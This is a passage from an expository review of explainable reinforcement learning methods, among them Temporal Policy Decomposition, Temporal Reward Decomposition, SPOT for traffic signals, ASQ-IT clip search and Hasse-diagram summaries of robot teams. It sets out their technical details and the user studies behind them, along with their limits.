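The method then simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, using a model of how the environment responds to actions and taking the most likely result at each step. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms a user would recognise, such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap", and a template turns these into sentences. For a question with a foil, the explanation can list only the consequences of the agent's policy that the foil doesn't share.

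This shows the user what lies ahead, but the written explanation leaves out much of the timing. The basic template gives the number of actions it covers, the most common action, and the situations and outcomes the agent will meet, so a trap at the second step would produce the same sentence as a trap at the ninth.

The most likely path can also be a poor guide to what usually happens. Moves in the grid occasionally go wrong. If each move succeeded 90% of the time, the most likely path of ten moves would contain no slips, but about 65% of journeys would contain at least one. If a slip could put the agent next to the monster, an explanation based on the most likely path would leave out the main reason for keeping away.

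### What users said they preferred

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations from the grid world and asked which one in each pair better helped them understand the agent. The explanations covered either the next action alone or the whole policy, and gave either all the consequences or only the difference from the second-best option. Afterwards, participants said which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and contained plenty of information.

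This is some evidence for explaining policies, but it doesn't show that explanations of single actions are less useful. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best action in such a simple grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The study was also a pilot, and participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do or find a fault in it.

The preference for plenty of information also fits poorly with reporting only differences. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a later user study in which people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones. The complete explanations were never worse, at least when they were a reasonable size.

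*TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to explain agents, adapts the simulated path to split a Q-value over time. It also splits the value by source of reward, after a language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each part separately. When the environment is partly random, however, the rewards along one likely path may not add up to the Q-value, which is an average over all paths.

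### One forecast for each future step

Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD) averages over possible paths but keeps the time steps separate instead of summing over them. It explains an action with a series of forecasts, one for each future step up to a chosen horizon (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*). Ruggeri developed TPD during doctoral research on mobile networks, where operators need to understand the programs that adjust their antennas (Ruggeri, 2025, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Optimization*).

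Each forecast is an *expected future outcome*. For a policy π, a state *s* and an action *a*, the expected outcome *h* steps ahead is

$$E_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[o_{t+h} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

The agent takes action *a* once and follows its policy from then on. The outcome *o* can be the reward or an event such as picking up a passenger. If *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value at a given step is the probability that the event happens at that step.

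When the outcome is the reward, the discounted forecasts add up to the Q-value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = E_1(s,a) + \gamma E_2(s,a) + \gamma^2 E_3(s,a) + \dots$$

This holds however random the environment is, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. A chart of the forecasts therefore contains everything in the Q-value plus the timing. The Q-value alone is not enough to work out the forecasts.

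A chart has to stop somewhere, and the discount limits how much it can leave out. If no outcome is larger than *M* in either direction, the part of the Q-value that comes after step *H* is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^H M}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, a horizon of 30 steps omits at most 0.42*M*, or about 4% of the largest possible total. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same horizon can omit up to 74*M* out of a possible 100*M*, so it could miss most of the reward a far-sighted agent expects.

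### Learning the totals, then subtracting

The forecasts come from a technique called fixed-horizon learning, which De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed for training agents. An ordinary Q-value covers the entire future. A fixed-horizon value covers only the next *h* steps, and the explainer learns one for every horizon in turn:

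1. The value for horizon 0 is zero, because it covers no steps.
2. The value for horizon 1 is the expected outcome of the next step.
3. The value for horizon 2 is the outcome of the next step plus the horizon-1 value of the state that follows, discounted once.
4. Each longer horizon builds in the same way on the one before it.

In symbols, with *s′* for the next state and *a′* for the action the policy takes there,

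$$Q_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[o_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q_{h-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Subtracting the value for one horizon from the value for the next leaves the contribution of a single step:

$$E_h(s,a) = \frac{Q_h(s,a) - Q_{h-1}(s,a)}{\gamma^{h-1}}$$

Here are the totals and the single steps for the delivery robot when the short corridor is blocked, without discounting.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
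| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long corridor, total so far | −1 | −2 | −3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Long corridor, this step | −1 | −1 | −1 | +9 | 0 | 0 |
| Short corridor, total so far | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | 4 |
| Short corridor, this step | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +9 |

The final totals are the Q-values. The rows for single steps show that they differ by 2 because the same delivery happens two moves later in one case than in the other.

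De Asis and colleagues were mainly interested in stability. Ordinary Q-learning updates an estimate partly from itself, and with neural networks the errors can compound until the values diverge. Fixed-horizon methods avoid this loop by updating each value only from those for shorter horizons. De Asis and colleagues mention as a further benefit that subtracting these values shows when an agent can expect each reward.

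Their agents chose the best action separately for each horizon. That would be wrong for an explanation, because an agent with two steps left may act quite differently from one with thirty. To explain an existing policy, the expected rewards at every horizon have to be calculated from that policy's own actions, as in the formula above.

The method must learn a separate set of values for every horizon. De Asis and colleagues describe a way to reduce this work for a fixed policy by learning only some horizons, for example every fifth or tenth. Subtracting the values for one learned horizon from those for the next would then give the total for a block of five or ten steps, which again hides the order of events within the block.

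### A taxi with 10 units of fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested TPD on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger, drive to a destination and watch its fuel. The explainer forecast 30 steps ahead with a discount factor of 1, so its forecasts needed no correction for discounting. However, the formula that limits how much reward the forecasts could omit divides by 1 − γ, which is zero here, so it gives no limit. The forecasts are complete if the trip ends within 30 steps, but they leave out anything that happens later.

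With 10 units of fuel, the taxi is expected to pick up the passenger at steps 4 to 5 and drop them off at about steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it refuels first, presumably because it doesn't have enough fuel for the direct trip, and delivers the passenger much later. The Q-value would presumably be lower with less fuel, but a longer route or a risk of running out on the way could also lower it. The forecasts show that the reason here is the refueling stop.

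Ruggeri and colleagues also compared moving south with moving east. Each action has its own series of forecasts, so a reader can see how the choice changes when the pickup, refuelling and drop-off are expected. As with the robot's two corridors, the comparison explains the gap between two Q-values by showing which events shift in time and by how much.

This comparison is narrower than the one van der Waa and colleagues proposed. TPD changes one move and then lets the agent return to its policy, while a foil can favour a different route for many steps. If a user wants to know why the taxi doesn't take the eastern road all the way, the forecast for a single move east may show the taxi making only a short detour and then turning back.

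### Small average errors and large single ones

The forecasts had small mean squared errors, but the largest single errors were between 0.12 and 0.28 for the actions the policy chose and up to 0.78 for other actions. An error of 0.78 in an event's probability would mean, for example, forecasting a 10% chance when the true chance is 88%.

A mean squared error can hide a mistake of that size. If one of 30 forecasts is wrong by 0.78 and the others are perfect, the mean squared error is only 0.02. In a task like the taxi's, most events have almost no chance of happening at most steps, so it is easy to forecast that they won't. Forecasts around a pickup or a drop-off are harder, and they are the ones a reader cares about.

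Subtracting one total from another can also increase the error, so the forecast for a step can be inaccurate even when both totals are fairly accurate. If the value for horizon 9 is 0.1 too low and the value for horizon 10 is 0.1 too high, the forecast for step 10 is 0.2 too high.

The larger errors for other actions matter because a contrastive explanation of why the taxi goes one way and not another requires a forecast of what would follow the rejected move. The explainer may forecast such moves less accurately because it saw fewer examples of them during training. Users should therefore trust its forecast for a rejected action less than its forecast for the action the taxi takes.

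### Many possible futures in one chart

TPD separates the steps, but each forecast is still an average over everything that might happen at that step. Suppose a taxi has an even chance of picking up its passenger at step 4 or step 5, and an even chance of dropping them off at step 9 or step 10. An early pickup might always lead to an early drop-off, or it might always lead to a late one instead, if the quick way to the passenger ends on the wrong side of a wall. The forecasts would be identical in both cases, because they give the chance of each event at each step without linking events at different steps.

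Averages can also hide the size of a risk. An expected reward of 0 at step 6 could mean that nothing will happen, or that the agent is equally likely to gain or lose 10 points. A thesis by Salomonsson extends the method to predict the full distribution of outcomes at every step. Salomonsson tested the extension on CartPole and on a simulated antenna-tilting task from Ericsson. Agents controlled with it performed about as well as with standard methods. The extension helps most with quantities such as rewards, because for an event that either happens or doesn't, the probability already gives the full distribution. Separate distributions for each step still wouldn't show whether an early pickup is followed by an early or late drop-off.

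Simulating whole sequences would keep those links. Saulières describes one method that summarises the future as a best-case, a worst-case and a most probable scenario. A reader can follow each scenario from beginning to end, but the three don't show how likely the outcomes between them are.

### Linking the forecasts to the inputs

A forecast shows what an action leads to, but not which inputs led the policy to choose it. For example, the forecasts for the lamp-following and buzzer-following robots would be identical. Comparing 10 and 9 units of fuel comes closer to identifying those inputs, since it shows that the plan depends on fuel. But someone first has to suspect that fuel matters and choose the right two levels, because the plan might not change at all between 15 and 14 units.

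*Temporal Reward Decomposition*, the method that Towers and colleagues illustrated with the drone, offers a more direct link. The agent's own network predicts the reward for each of the next *N* steps, plus one number for everything after that. These predictions add up to the Q-value, which the agent uses to choose its actions, so they are part of the decision. TPD, by contrast, can learn what follows from an action without access to the agent's own estimates. If the agent picks a route because it wrongly expects a reward there, the network's predictions would include the mistake, while accurate TPD forecasts would show only that the reward never comes.

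Towers and colleagues had to retrain existing agents to make these predictions. In three Atari games, agents that predicted 25 steps ahead scored slightly higher than the originals, and training ran about 10% slower. The explanations used agents that predicted the next 40 rewards. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits a game where it can shoot only occasionally. The first two rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40 because its timing was less certain.

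Towers and colleagues used the separate predictions of future rewards to draw a saliency map for each one. In one Breakout scene, the ball mattered most to the reward expected at the next step, and the bricks mattered more to the reward expected 40 steps later. An ordinary saliency map for the Q-value would have merged the two. These maps need the same checks as any other saliency map.

Forty numbers per action are a lot to read, and longer tasks would need more. Towers and colleagues suggest grouping several steps into each prediction. With groups of two, the predictions for the drone's coins become 0.95 for the first two steps and 1.76 for the next two. This is shorter but no longer shows that the first step brings no coins.

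### A test with 100 people

Ruggeri and colleagues did not test their forecasts on users, but Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested similar ones, from Temporal Reward Decomposition, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation.

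| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease of identifying the goal (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of what followed a similar past decision | 53.0% | 3.23 |
| Text and chart of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 |

People who saw the forecasts did better than the 25% expected from guessing, mainly because of one goal. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and 50.5% did. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%. Those agents differed in the size and frequency of their rewards, which a Q-value hides, but most people apparently couldn't connect the pattern to a goal.

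The forecasts also received the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) had intended the charts for people who know reinforcement learning well and added summaries written by a language model for everyone else. The thesis reports that users preferred its explanations of the future to the alternatives, but in the ratings from the test with 100 people, this was true of the videos and not of the forecast rewards.

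The videos may have been easier because they showed events, while a chart of rewards shows when points arrive but not what earned them. TPD might help because it can forecast named events such as a pickup. Readers would still have to follow several probabilities over 30 steps, and nobody has yet tested whether people can use them to explain or predict what the taxi does.

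## Traffic signals and agent teams: short summaries with the steps still available

Thirty forecasts for every possible action would be too much to read for someone supervising an agent while it works. A compromise is to show a short summary first and keep the details available. A tool called SPOT does this for a traffic-signal controller, giving a paragraph and a tree of possible futures for each decision. Two other tools, one for single agents and one for teams of robots, provide details when the user asks a question. All three reduce the amount of reading, but the user still has to recognise when the details are worth checking.

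### A tree of futures at every decision

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT (Sampling Policy Observation Tree), which is designed for an operator who receives an agent's recommendations and can override them. The paper's agent controls the signals at a simulated crossroads. Every five seconds it chooses one of four *phases*, each giving a green light to movements that don't conflict. Its reward is negative when the cars' total waiting time goes up.

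At each decision, SPOT builds a tree:

1. Draw 100 actions at random from the policy's probabilities for the current state, and count how often each one comes up.
2. Simulate each of these actions once to find the state it leads to.
3. Repeat from every new state until the tree is three decisions deep.

With four phases, the tree contains up to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 future states, covering the next 15 seconds. It can also store the reward at each state and the agent's estimate of the return from there.

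Gozlan and Goldman prove that, with enough draws, the most frequent action in the tree will be the policy's most probable one. This guarantee is modest because the policy's probabilities already identify that action without a tree. The proof doesn't cover the simulated futures, which are the reason for building the tree.

Random draws can also leave out an alternative. An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never coming up in 100 draws, in which case the explanation has no branch for it. If the agent is very confident, the operator may therefore have no alternatives to compare, even when that confidence is misplaced. SPOT also simulates each action only once in each state, whereas Temporal Policy Decomposition averages over many outcomes. If the traffic is random, a SPOT branch may therefore show an unusual outcome.

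### From 84 states to one paragraph

Nobody could read such a tree every five seconds, so SPOT condenses it in four stages:

1. **Decode the observation.** The agent receives 21 numbers about the signals and the eight incoming lanes. SPOT translates them into terms an operator would use, such as a "light" queue.
2. **Extract two paths.** The planned path follows the most frequent action at each level of the tree. The contrasting path starts with the second most frequent action and follows the most frequent one after that. SPOT then labels the trend in each quantity along each path, including rewards, queues and the agent's confidence.
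3. **Keep the informative trends.** A filter removes small or inconsistent changes.
4. **Score the paths and write the paragraph.** Each remaining aspect votes for one of the paths. A high total for the planned path gives the label TRUST, an intermediate total gives WATCH, and a strongly negative one gives INTERVENE. The paragraph contains the label, the main signals behind it and the agent's confidence. If the label is INTERVENE, it also names a better phase and explains why.

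The two paths contain at most 6 of the 84 future states. The contrast also covers only the agent's second choice, so the operator won't learn from the paragraph that the third choice would have been best.

The trend labels depend mainly on the difference between the first and last values, so a queue that grew from two cars to nine and shrank back to two would count as flat. SPOT labels a change flat if it is smaller than 20% of the agent's estimated return at the start, and large if it exceeds 60%. The paper gives the same thresholds for every quantity, despite their different units. If the estimated return were −10, any change smaller than 2 would count as flat, including every possible change in the agent's confidence, which lies between 0 and 1.

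Adding up the votes hides disagreement. A total near zero could mean that nothing stood out, or that strong signals for both paths cancelled.

SPOT condenses each step but doesn't summarise the whole episode, so an hour of simulated traffic, with 720 decisions, produces 720 paragraphs. Gozlan and Goldman suggest summarising the agent's overall behaviour with trees from a few varied states where the choice of action matters most, similar to how clips are selected in HIGHLIGHTS. They haven't implemented this yet.

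### An accident beyond the sensors

To demonstrate SPOT, Gozlan and Goldman parked a car in a northbound lane at step 120 and left it there for ten minutes. The sensors cover only the area near the stop line, so the agent still observed a light queue while traffic built up behind the parked car.

At step 122, the agent strongly favoured keeping the current phase. SPOT labelled the decision INTERVENE and recommended another phase that led to less waiting in the simulated futures. A SHAP chart for the same step showed which inputs had influenced the agent's choice, but not what that choice would lead to. At step 172, SPOT labelled the agent's choice TRUST.

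This is weak evidence that SPOT detects hidden problems. Gozlan and Goldman analyse only two decisions out of 720. They don't report whether following the advice reduced waiting times, or which label step 122 would have received without the accident. The car had been there for only ten seconds, so the other phase might have been better anyway.

The simulated futures could also reflect the accident only if the simulator included the parked car. In a real city, someone would have to add to the simulator any accident that the sensors missed. The lane was still blocked at step 172, so an operator who read only that paragraph could have correctly trusted the agent's choice without learning about the accident.

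Gozlan and Goldman plan user studies but have not run any. The closest evidence comes from self-driving cars. *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning* (Goldman, Bustin and colleagues, 2025) tested short automatic notifications about a car's decisions on 800 people during simulated drives. People who received them reported significantly less misunderstanding than people who had only a moving display. Understanding improved among people who had used driver-assistance systems, and among newcomers who didn't already distrust them. Trust increased only in narrower groups.

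### Searching for a behaviour

SPOT explains every decision, even if no one has a question about it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets users describe a behaviour and watch clips that match. The researchers first record the agent in many simulated runs. An expert then chooses statements that are true or false in each frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and writes code to check them.

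In early trials with the game Frogger, people typed requests in their own words, but many, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague to search for. In the final version, the user chooses from menus how the clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. For a motorway agent, the menus allow 30,000 different queries.

The software translates each query into *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for describing the order of events. For example, a user might want clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind a car at some point, and ends in lane 4:

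$$(\text{lane 1} \land \text{behind}) \land F\,\neg\text{behind} \land F\,G\,\text{lane 4}$$

The part in brackets describes the first frame. *F* means "at some point", *G* means "from here to the end of the clip", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The software then turns the formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads the recording one frame at a time and keeps track of how much of the pattern has appeared. Here is a short invented recording:

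| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Behind a car | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The automaton reads forwards and completes the pattern at frame 5. A reversed version then reads backwards from frame 5 until it reaches a suitable start at frame 2. The user sees frames 2 to 5, and the search continues from frame 6. The search itself took about 0.2 seconds on average.

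As with HIGHLIGHTS clips, viewers have to work out the agent's reasons. The search can also use only the statements the expert chose. Users asked for ways to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars, but the menus didn't offer these, so no query could isolate a fault that depended on speed.

### What people did with the search tool

In the first of two studies, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people without training in logic to match queries to clips and descriptions, and analysed the answers of 38. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. About 90% of the mistakes came from confusing positions such as "behind" and "in front of", or from misunderstanding the condition on the middle of the clip. That condition lets a user ask about the steps between a start and an end, so ignoring it makes the tool much less precise.

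In the second study, 13 graduate students tried to diagnose a faulty motorway agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. After seeing two clips of the fault, all the students proposed possible triggers, then used their tool to test them.

| Result | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
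| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact trigger among first ideas | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched while testing ideas | 30 | 47 |

ASQ-IT seems to have helped people test ideas more than come up with the right one. Three of the HIGHLIGHTS users rejected the correct trigger in favour of a broader, partly correct answer. They couldn't request the clips they needed, and one said that even 100 videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute". ASQ-IT users could search for a suspected trigger and check whether the fault followed.

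There were too few students to tell whether one tool is better. If the tools were equally good and five of the 13 students were going to succeed, chance alone would put at least four of them in the ASQ-IT group nearly a third of the time. *ASQ-IT* (2023), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, already described these studies.

Getting detail on demand also took effort. ASQ-IT users each submitted between 2 and 12 queries while testing their ideas, and one student watched 72 videos. That student started with a mistaken theory about the car's speed, noticed a pattern in the clips and eventually found the right trigger. Exploring can therefore lead people to questions they didn't have at first, at least when they have a reason to keep looking.

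### A summary and three questions for a team

A team of robots adds another difficulty because the order of events may be unknown. Boggess and colleagues study robots that each follow their own policy, see only nearby squares and share no clock. If one robot checks some stairs while another fights a fire elsewhere, their records don't show which finished first.

Their summary is a *Hasse diagram*, in which an arrow connects two tasks only when their order is known. Suppose robot 1 checks the stairs, robot 2 fights the fire, and then they rescue a victim together. The diagram has arrows from the stairs and from the fire to the victim, but none between the stairs and the fire.

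To build the diagram, the algorithm goes through each robot's list of completed tasks. For each task, it creates a box or, if one already exists, adds the robot's name to it. It draws an arrow from the robot's previous task, then removes any arrow that duplicates a longer route. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram preserves the order of every robot's tasks. But the diagram omits the moves between tasks, so a robot that wandered before reaching the stairs looks the same as one that went straight there.

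In a search-and-rescue mission with nine robots and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 boxes on average, while the baseline graphs had 534. But each diagram covers one episode and the baseline covers 100. All 100 diagrams were different in this case, so showing every episode would take about 800 boxes. People in the user study saw the three most frequent plans, which cover only 3% of the episodes when every plan is different.

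For more detail, the user can ask three kinds of question. The answers come from the diagrams of many simulated episodes.

| Question | How the program finds the answer | Example of an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When do robots 2 and 4 do task C? | It finds the shortest set of conditions that separates the points where they did C from other points in the diagrams. | Task A must be complete, and task B may need to be. |
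| Why don't they do C when only A is complete? | It compares the user's situation with the points where they did C and looks for missing conditions. | Task B may need to be complete. |
| What do the robots do after C? | It collects the tasks that come directly after C in the diagrams. | D and E, and possibly B. |

The word "may" marks a task whose order relative to C is unknown. The program finds the conditions by describing each point as a list of true and false statements and applying the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas.

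These answers can sound more definite than they are. "Must" means a condition separated the recorded cases. The program doesn't test whether the robots' policies depend on that condition. If the robots always clear an obstacle first because it happens to be on their way, the answer could present clearing it as a requirement.

The answer to a "what" question lists every task that directly followed C in any of the episodes, whether it did so once or every time. In a food-gathering game with nine tasks, the answer listed all eight other tasks as coming next.

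An answer can also be too long to use. In a simulated warehouse with 19 tasks, the answer to one "when" question contained 153 conditions, all marked "may". The baseline's answer was even longer, with 267.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) raises a related concern about the group's earlier method for centrally controlled teams, from *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That method's answers look like local explanations, but they describe likely paths rather than one particular run. The newer method also draws its conditions from many episodes, so it could suggest what usually has to happen before robot 2 rescues a victim, but not why robot 2 turned back on one occasion.

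Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people, who answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the summaries and 3.1 with the baseline graphs. In a separate study of 21 people, the answers to all three kinds of question led to significantly more correct predictions than the baseline's answers. Participants also rated these answers higher than the baseline's for understanding, trust and five other qualities.

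The second comparison may have favoured the new method. One question asked people to select every task that *could* come after a robot checked the stairs. The new method listed both certain and possible tasks, while the baseline listed only certain ones, so people who relied on the baseline might not have had enough information to answer.

### The problem of knowing what to ask

Detail on demand helps only if something prompts the user to ask for it. For example, the delivery robot might take the short corridor once when the lamp is red, while a summary of 100 deliveries mentions only its usual rule. A search tool could find the odd delivery in a fraction of a second, but the user has no reason to look for it because the summary mentions nothing unusual.

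None of the studies of these tools tests this argument. The students who used ASQ-IT knew that the agent was faulty and had seen the fault before they searched for its trigger. Boggess and colleagues chose the questions for their participants and tested the summaries and answers separately, so no participant had to read a summary and decide what to ask next.

Older research supports the link between surprise and questions. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) showed ten pairs of players a 16-minute recording of the strategy game StarCraft II and told them that one of the competitors was an AI, although both were human professionals. About half of the "why" and "why not" questions came from seeing something unexpected, or from not seeing something expected. Two pairs who described the play as standard asked no such questions. However,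 two other pairs asked 140 of the study's 202 questions, so the results depend heavily on a few people.

Access to the full recording wasn't enough either. The viewers could pause, rewind and inspect any part of the map, and some spent an hour on the recording, but they still missed events that mattered to them. One was startled to discover an important building that they hadn't noticed the player constructing. A summary might have helped if it mentioned the building, but it might have made matters worse if it didn't.

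People also may not realise that they need more detail. In their test with 100 people, Towers and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confidence and accuracy, so people who feel well informed may still need to read more. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), nine users of a tutoring program gave their reasons for never opening its explanations. Four saw no need for them, three hadn't noticed the button and two didn't want to be distracted. This wasn't a study of reinforcement learning, but an operator could ignore a "show details" button for the same reasons.

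*TalkToAgent* accepts questions in ordinary language, but users who want a comparison with another course of action still have to specify the alternative themselves.

SPOT's labels can help with this, since INTERVENE draws attention to a decision before the operator has thought of a question. But the labels depend on fixed rules, so a problem the rules miss could receive the label TRUST, which might discourage the operator from looking further. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS clips to get a general impression and then using ASQ-IT to investigate. But some students complained that the clips showed the moments around a crash without the event that had triggered it.

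Readers could also search for exceptions to the summary. Someone who reads that the robot takes the short corridor when the lamp is green could ask for every clip in which it takes it when the lamp is red. Readers could form a similar question from each general statement. The red-lamp search would find the odd delivery, provided the expert had included the lamp's colour among the statements the tool can search for.

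It is also unclear how much follow-up questions add. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as mixed, citing the better first guesses of the HIGHLIGHTS users and another study in which people often didn't know which inputs to change first. They propose a benchmark in which a language model tries to repair deliberately broken agents using different explanation methods. Limiting how often the model can use a method would show how much of the benefit comes from asking again. They haven't run the benchmark yet, and it wouldn't test whether a summary prompts anyone to look for a problem, because the model would know from the start that the agent was broken.
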